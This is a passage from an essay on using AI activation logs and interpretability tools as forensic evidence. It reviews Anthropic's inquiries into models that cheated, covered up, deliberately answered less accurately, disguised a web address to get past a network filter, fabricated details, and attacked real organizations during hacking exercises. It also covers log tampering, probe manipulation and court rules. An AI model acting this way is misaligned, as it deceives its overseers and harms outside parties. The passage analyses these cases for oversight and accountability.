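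Anthropic suggests that such a feature both represents the forbidden action, which can bring the idea to mind, and carries a negative connotation, which can trigger a refusal. As evidence, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative, starting with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was modest, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

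If this is right, an active transgression feature is better evidence of knowledge than of purpose. A person who thinks "I shouldn't be doing this" while taking money from a till knows it is wrong, but the thought isn't why they take it, and a stronger version of it might have stopped them. So an investigator who finds the feature active during a bad act can't assume it caused the act.

The investigators also asked whether training had produced the bad behavior. They cut transcripts off just before various kinds of misconduct and gave them to both the final model and the base model, which had learned only to predict text. The final model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the base model, but acted deceptively or destructively somewhat less often. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data found examples that had rewarded closely related behavior.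 Attempts to trace the changes to particular features mostly failed.

### Weaknesses of the inquiry

Anthropic does not say whether it stored the activations while the model was working or recomputed them afterwards. It says it analyzed activations "across transcripts", which suggests that it recomputed them but doesn't establish this.

The difference may matter because the investigators worked with several early versions of the model. Anthropic trained the autoencoder on a snapshot from one point in training, and doesn't say whether the version it examined in each episode was the one that had acted. If a different version reread the transcript, its activations show how a closely related model represented the conduct. That might be informative, but it wouldn't be a record of the activations of the version that acted.

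The cover-up analysis rests on two transcripts that the investigators chose because something had gone wrong in them. Anthropic doesn't report how often the same features are active in comparable sessions where the model behaved well, so nobody can calculate how much weight they deserve as evidence. Anthropic's wider monitoring of training shows that such features can be active when the model does nothing wrong. Software flagged transcripts with unusually strong features for deception and other concerns, and a Claude model sorted the results, discarding groups in which the feature was active only because the monitored model was reading about the concept or writing fiction. In one of the remaining transcripts, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a tool for this. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution, but a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing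 was active as it considered doing so.

Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may invent details, but treats a concept as solidly supported if the concept recurs, especially across several tokens. That rule is untested for claims about motive.

Even the basic facts of the leaked-answer episode are unclear. In the detailed account, the model submitted the leaked value, but in the opening summary of what seems to be the same case, it tried to solve the problem independently and made sure its answer wasn't too accurate. The card prints only excerpts from the transcript, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

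At Chism's trial, experts for each side studied the same recordings and could challenge each other's interpretations. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained the model, chose the transcripts, built the tools and interpreted the results. It published findings that embarrassed it, which is a reason not to simply assume bias. But outside reviewers often have only the published documents to examine. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for instance, assesses how transparent and verifiable a later system card is, but doesn't evaluate the models.

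### Later inquiries in 2026

That later card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, appeared in June. For most of the later stage of training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript instead of a sample. It then gave suspicious transcripts to a Claude investigator that could use natural language autoencoders. Anthropic had already used an investigator of this kind for its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on May 28.

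An automated investigator can examine far more sessions, but its instructions can bias what it finds. Anthropic told the investigator to look for places where the model's internal representations contradicted its stated reasoning. An investigator with those instructions is likely to find contradictions, including some that a neutral reader would dismiss.

Some of the cases it found are persuasive. In one test, Mythos 5 was forbidden to use the internet directly, and a filter rejected its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, then disguised the address so the filter wouldn't recognize it. The autoencoder's descriptions of its activations referred to a deliberate trick to get past the filter. In another test, the model described in detail an image that was missing from the conversation, while the descriptions of its activations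 repeatedly referred to fabrication.

Anthropic was also more careful about what such descriptions mean. It says that, by themselves, the descriptions indicate that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. By that standard, several of the April readings would need more support. The June card doesn't always meet the standard either, since its executive summary says the analyses indicate that Mythos 5 "is aware" that its reckless actions are transgressive.

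The most thorough inquiry came in September. In four incidents, Claude models taking part in hacking exercises attacked real organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and said the models appeared to have believed the targets were part of a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

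The central question was whether Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that outsiders then installed, really believed that it was in a simulation. Under the Code, the answer could separate a knowing act from a lesser one. Anthropic approached the question in several ways:

- **Showing the evidence out of context.** Investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the session separately. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the session itself, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps.
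- **Asking questions partway through.** When investigators paused the transcript and asked about real-world harm, the model admitted the possibility in 13% of answers. If they described the answer as a private note, it did so in 27%.
- **Editing the transcript.** Just before the model committed to its plan, investigators added signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. An unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from using the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.
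- **Reading the activations.** The model called its surroundings simulated in 234 steps. In 44 of these, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that they were real.

The edited transcripts are the most revealing because the model did not hold back more often as its doubts about the simulation grew, as it should have if its conduct depended on believing in the simulation. That looks like recklessness at least, although Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly.

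Anthropic calls the evidence from activations only weakly suggestive. It says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It also notes that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe what the model is writing. The same objection applies to "self-justification" in the verbalizer's output for the leaked-answer episode.

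Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding more evidence that the company was real made no difference to its behavior. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of continuations in which it engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. This is good evidence that Opus 4.7 acted on a belief about permission rather than out of ignorance of the target. In April, Anthropic's only evidence of a similar belief in the blocked-permission case was the verbalizer's output. Editing that transcript in the same way would have been a better test.

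A third model stopped its attack when it recognized a real company's name. When investigators reran it from that point, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. The original transcript alone would have made the model seem more conscientious, or at least more cautious, than it was.

These incidents also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anyone can check Anthropic's reading of the Mythos 5 transcript, which is now public, but checking its reading of the activations would require the model's weights, which Anthropic has not released.

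## Tampering, custody and admissibility of the record

Suppose the government sues over the billing agent's claims, and the company that developed the model defends itself with an activation log. The company's expert testifies that the agent's activations represented the code as valid when the agent wrote it. If that is wrong, the fault could lie in any of three places:

- the record, if someone changed the log after the software wrote it
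- the model, if its activations would mislead even an honest expert
- the reading, if the expert tried many layers, probes and thresholds and reported the combination that suited the company

Cryptography can protect the record well, but it does much less about a misleading model or a selective expert.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, which Ojewale and colleagues use for their audit trails, always produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Anyone who noted the log's hash in March can therefore check in November whether a copy of the log has changed since then.

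If the company keeps the hash next to the log, however, an employee who edits the log can simply replace the hash. Ojewale and colleagues make this harder by linking the entries in a chain. Each hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash, and the word "GENESIS" fills the gap at the start. For three entries, *e*₁ to *e*₃, the hashes are

*h*₁ = *H*("GENESIS", *e*₁)

*h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *e*₂)

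*h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *e*₃)

where *H* is the hash function. Suppose that in May an employee changes "expired" to "valid" in the first entry of the billing agent's log. The hashes in this table are invented, and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Hash in March | Hash recomputed after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent reads that the code has expired | 4f1a | c83e |
| Software saves the activations | 9b20 | 17d5 |
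| Agent submits the claim | e67c | 502b |

If the employee changes only the entry, its hash no longer matches. If they correct that hash too, the next one no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. But a computer can quickly recalculate the whole chain, producing a forged log in which every hash matches.

Recalculating a hash chain doesn't by itself show that a log is intact. A completely rewritten log passes the test, and so does one that has lost its last 50 entries, because the remaining entries still fit together. Ojewale and colleagues therefore overstate the test when they say that an auditor can use it to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. To detect either change, the auditor needs an original hash from the rewritten or missing entries, in a copy that the company couldn't change.

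A signed timestamp can reveal later changes to the log. The company sends its latest hash to an outside service, say every hour, and the service adds the time and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the service never sees the log. If the company rewrites its March entries in May, the new chain gives the hash 502b where the signed timestamp has e67c.

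A timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time. The company could still edit an entry in the hour before it sends the hash. It could also invent a log in October and get a valid October timestamp, so an investigator should be suspicious of timestamps that come long after the events recorded.

Ojewale and colleagues also recommend append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them. The amount of protection depends on who can turn the setting off. They suggest that a neutral party could run a log to which several organizations contribute.

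### What an intact log can leave out

An entry can be false from the start. If a bug attaches another clinic's activations to the billing agent's transcript, the software will hash and timestamp the incorrect entry just as it would a correct one.

A log can also be incomplete without looking incomplete. The company might log only some sessions, or run the agent for an afternoon with logging switched off. Ojewale and colleagues say that verification establishes completeness only relative to the stored log. The best check is usually a record that someone else keeps. Medicare has its own list of the claims it received, and if the log has no session for one of them, the company would need to explain why.

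Even a complete and truthful log would show the order of events but not what caused them, as Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge. If the agent read the fee schedule at 10:02 and wrote the wrong code at 10:04, the log would not show whether the schedule affected the choice.

### Committing to the weights

An investigator usually can't repeat an event to check the record of it. Activations are an exception, because the same weights and tokens give the same numbers, apart from rounding. A company can take advantage of this by committing to its weights in advance:

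1. Before it deploys the model, the company publishes a hash of the weights, which doesn't reveal them.
2. At the end of each session, it gives the clinic a hash of the transcript and the activation log.
3. In November, the company hands the weights, transcript and log to an investigator, who checks them against the hashes.
4. The investigator replays the transcript and compares the recomputed activations with the logged ones.

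If the company edited the activations before hashing them, they won't match the replay. If it edited them afterward, they won't match the hash it gave the clinic. It also can't substitute a more innocent-looking model, because that model's weights would have the wrong hash.

The company can still cheat by editing the transcript before it computes the hash. If it deletes the line saying that the code had expired and runs the model on what remains, it gets activations that match the false transcript. The agent's choice of code may even look more natural. The clinic can guard against this by keeping its own copy, or at least its own hash, of everything it sent and received.

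Rounding also lets a forger make small changes undetected, since the investigator has to tolerate small differences. Suppose the investigator accepts any logged vector that differs from the recomputed one by up to 1% of its length. In a model with Kimi K2's width, a random error is spread over 7,168 dimensions, so typically only about 1/√7,168, or 1/85, of its length lies along a particular probe's direction. A forger can put the entire 1% in that direction and move the probe's score about 85 times as far as a random error of the same size. The investigator should therefore run the probe on the recomputed activations and use the logged ones only for comparison.

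### Checking a model that the company keeps secret

Developers of closed models don't normally give outsiders their weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check their work without the weights. It was aimed at a different fraud, in which a provider charges for one model and secretly runs a cheaper one.

In this system, the provider publishes a hash of the full-precision weights. As the model answers a request, the server saves the scores used to choose each token and sends the customer a hash of them. The hash also covers a random number, because otherwise someone might work out the scores by hashing likely guesses until one matched. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and sends requests, then reveals its identity and demands a proof. The provider must recompute the scores at full precision, using the same tokens, in a way that lets the auditor verify the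 calculation without seeing the weights. In the experiments, this took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor meant to be safe even from the machine's owner. The auditor learns only how far the saved scores were from the recomputed ones.

Guo and colleagues measured that distance on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1. When the server ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in BF16 as claimed, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. That share rose to 1.7% when the server used an 8-bit format instead, and to 11% when it substituted an 8-billion-parameter model.

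The everyday cost is low. The server saves about a kilobyte per token, compared with about 874 for a full activation log of a model like K2, and loses 1% of its speed at most. Proofs are expensive, however, taking 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. Guo and colleagues therefore audit a random sample. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the test catches only 1% of dishonest answers, then each audit has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. The number of audits needed for a 95% chance is

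*N* = log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

which doesn't depend on how many billions of requests the provider handles. But this assumes that a single failed audit is enough to condemn the provider. To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues would allow up to three failures in a day's 3,000 audits, and then the chance of catching this cheat on a given day is only about 35%. It would still be very unlikely to escape for a month.

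Guo and colleagues assume a provider that cheats on at least a tenth of its requests to save money. In a lawsuit over the billing agent, a company with an embarrassing session would have a reason to forge only that one, and random audits would almost certainly miss it. But a court could demand a proof of that specific session. For a ten-minute session, the proof would take roughly three to six days, which is reasonable in a fraud case.

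The provider would need to have kept the data, though, and the proposal lets it delete the saved scores after a set period if nobody asks for an audit. The proof also covers the token scores but not the activations. In principle, an enclave could compute a probe's score from the same weights and release only the result, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

No such proof can vouch for the model itself, because training can make a model's internal signals misleading while every recorded number remains genuine.

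### Choosing the layer, the probe and the threshold

An expert with an authentic record can still get a misleading result by looking in enough places. Suppose a probe raises a false alarm on 1% of honest sessions, and the government's expert trains a version of it for each of K2's 61 layers. If the layers' errors were independent, the chance that at least one version would flag an honest session would be

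1 − 0.99⁶¹ ≈ 46%

Neighboring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but could still be far above 1%. The company's expert could instead report a layer where the probe found nothing. Either expert could testify truthfully about the layer they chose and still badly mislead a jury that didn't hear about the other 60.

The threshold matters as much as the layer. Guo and colleagues tried several ways of setting theirs, and on one Qwen model the most permissive setting caught 5.1% of dishonest answers, compared with 0.44% for the strictest. Its estimated false alarm rate was about 3,000 times as high, though still at most 6 in 100,000. No honest answer in the experiments had failed the test, so Guo and colleagues extrapolated these rates from the shape of the distribution's tail. An expert who tells a jury that a method is wrong once in 100,000 times should have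 to say whether anyone has observed such an error.

Experts can avoid suspicion that they picked a convenient result by committing to their method, as the company commits to its weights. Before opening the March log, each side could write down its layer, probe and threshold, and send a hash of the document to a timestamping service. This wouldn't improve a bad probe, but it would prevent the experts from adjusting it after seeing which answer helped their side.

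### Who holds the evidence

A timestamp protects a record only from the moment the timestamp is requested. For the period before that, an investigator has to ask about custody, meaning who has held the record since it was made and who could have changed it. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) describes the standard practice for digital evidence, which is to document every step from copying the data to the final analysis.

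Murtuza examined three popular programs that run language models on a user's own computer, and recovered prompt histories from plain text files. If the clinic runs its agent this way, it holds the evidence against it in files that anyone with a text editor can change. An investigator who seizes the computer can preserve the files as they are, but can't be sure that no one changed them before the seizure.

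If the clinic rents the model, the developer may hold the weights, the log and the tools for reading the log, and may also be the defendant. Nobody seems to have litigated over a language model's activations yet, but investigators and courts have dealt with similar problems in crashes of automated cars.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself. The human operator was supposed to be watching the road, but was streaming a television show on her phone. Investigators from the NTSB, the U.S. agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what its software had made of the pedestrian:

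| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
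| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

The software detected her in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. It recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because it was concerned about false alarms. After that second, a crash was unavoidable within the software's braking limits. The software was not designed to brake hard merely to reduce the damage, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

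This comes close to the thought log that Chalmers describes. The NTSB didn't need a probe to find out that the software had treated the woman as a bicycle, because Uber's engineers had written the category "bicycle" into the program, along with rules for what the car should do about one. The billing agent's activations have no such labels. (Even readable labels don't prevent every slip. In NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the table gives the first classification as "vehicle", while the text says that it was "other", the software's term for an unknown object.)

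The investigators depended heavily on Uber. The group that examined the automation consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit, and a technical adviser from Volvo, which had built the car. Uber supplied a summary of the data and, when the NTSB asked, a playback of the sensor information. The NTSB could check some facts against other sources, such as the operator's phone records, but it had no independent recording of what the software had computed.

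There is good reason to believe the timeline anyway, because it was damaging to Uber. A company falsifying its log would be unlikely to invent evidence that its software had discarded a pedestrian's earlier locations. A log that cleared the company would deserve more scrutiny.

The NTSB asked whether Uber's later changes would have made a difference, and Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. Uber reported that the new version would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This counterfactual replay deserves scrutiny because Uber ran it and had the most to gain from the answer, and the NTSB is careful to attribute the result to Uber. The newer version also included other changes, so the test couldn't show which changes mattered.

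The case also shows that an unaltered recording can mislead. In video from one of the car's cameras, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before the collision, which suggests that the operator had little chance of seeing her. But when NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hour a few days later, they could see considerably better than the video implied. A hash would have confirmed that the video was authentic, but not that it showed what a person in the driver's seat could have seen.

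### Benavides v. Tesla

Uber handed over its data, but in a case over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, the injured man and the family of the woman who died spent years trying to get the data from their crash from Tesla.

George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he looked away from the road to find his dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

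After a crash, a Tesla's computer packages its data into a snapshot and sends it to the company, which can use it to make a video of what the car's systems detected. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs began asking for the snapshot data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla. The company then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along, but called the failure to find it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence.

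Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the plaintiffs nearly lost the evidence. After Tesla's server confirmed receiving the crash snapshot, the car marked its own copy for deletion. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the unit containing the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. Switching the unit on risked a software update that could overwrite the deleted files. When Tesla proposed switching it on again in 2024, a hacker advising the plaintiffs objected. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the snapshot within minutes.

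An engineer on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" its own server copy, but according to the court's order, Tesla still had it. Someone may have removed the index entries that Tesla later searched but left the files in place.

Judge Beth Bloom didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the snapshot on purpose. The plaintiffs had asked for a default judgment, or for an order treating the car as defective without further proof. Federal courts usually reserve such penalties for willful or bad-faith conduct. Bloom ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and awarded $243 million against it.

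The missing data may itself have affected the verdict. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla complained that the plaintiffs spent much of the trial accusing it of a cover-up. According to the motion, Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed a guilty conscience about the car's defects. Tesla asked for a new trial partly on this ground. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla was expected to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

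Once both sides had the snapshot, they mostly agreed on what the car had detected. In the hacker's video of the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, distances it would cover in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 miles an hour. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) adds that the car correctly recognized that it was leaving the area where it could drive, but neither alerted McGee nor activated its emergency brakes. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video proved McGee could have reacted if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him. Both claims can be true, and no log could settle the remaining dispute over who was responsible.

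The plaintiffs succeeded because the car's computer, which was outside Tesla's control, held a second copy of the data and the server's confirmation that Tesla had received the first. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data so much that he couldn't recover a snapshot from a similar accident today. A clinic that rents a language model has no equivalent of the car's computer. If the developer gave the clinic a signed hash of the record after every session, the developer couldn't later deny having made the record or substitute a different one. But nobody can reconstruct a log from its hash, so to protect against loss as well as forgery, the clinic or a third party would need to hold a copy of the record itself.

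### Authenticity and reliability in U.S. courts

The US Federal Rules of Evidence have separate rules for whether a record is genuine and whether an expert's conclusions from it are sound. The standard for genuineness is much easier to meet.

To authenticate an exhibit, a party needs enough evidence for a jury to find that the exhibit is what the party says it is. Since 2017, two rules have let a qualified person provide that evidence for digital records in a written certificate instead of testifying in court. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the person certifying the copy usually compares its hash with the original's. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

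For the billing agent, one engineer could certify under Rule 902(13) that the logging software accurately saves the residual stream. Another could certify under Rule 902(14) that the copy in court matches the file on the server. Under the official note to Rule 902(13), a certificate establishes only authenticity. In the note's example, a printout of a web page containing a defamatory statement may be authentic, but the defendant can still argue that someone else posted the statement.

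When a probe's result is itself an electronic record, it is easy to confuse the record's authenticity with the result's accuracy. If the monitoring software printed "deception: 0.97" in March, an engineer can truthfully certify that it did. But the certificate doesn't show that the agent was being deceptive, any more than a certified polygraph chart shows that a suspect was lying.

Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert to draw that conclusion must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how widely they accept it. Murtuza expects evidence from local language models to face the same questions.

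Semrau's brain scan failed this test partly because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. An expert with the billing agent's weights could measure a probe's error rate on the agent itself, but the figure would be less persuasive if only the company could check it. A judge can order the company to give the other side's expert access to the weights under a confidentiality order, or appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706. Otherwise, the opposing lawyer could cross-examine the company's expert but couldn't test the answers.

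Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it may not cover a machine's output when a party offers it without calling an expert to explain it. Courts generally don't treat purely machine-generated output as hearsay, because no person made the statement. Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by holding such output to Rule 702's reliability standards whenever a human witness offering the same conclusion would have to meet them. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. A party could then no longer give the jury the "deception: 0.97" printout with only an engineer's certificate.

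Proposed Rule 707 isn't in force. The federal judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. The Supreme Court normally sends new rules to Congress by May 1, and they take effect on December 1 of the same year. On that timetable, Rule 707 couldn't apply before December 2027. For now, a lawyer who wants to keep out an unexplained probe score can argue that it is really expert opinion, or ask the judge to exclude it under Rule 403 because it would mislead the jury.
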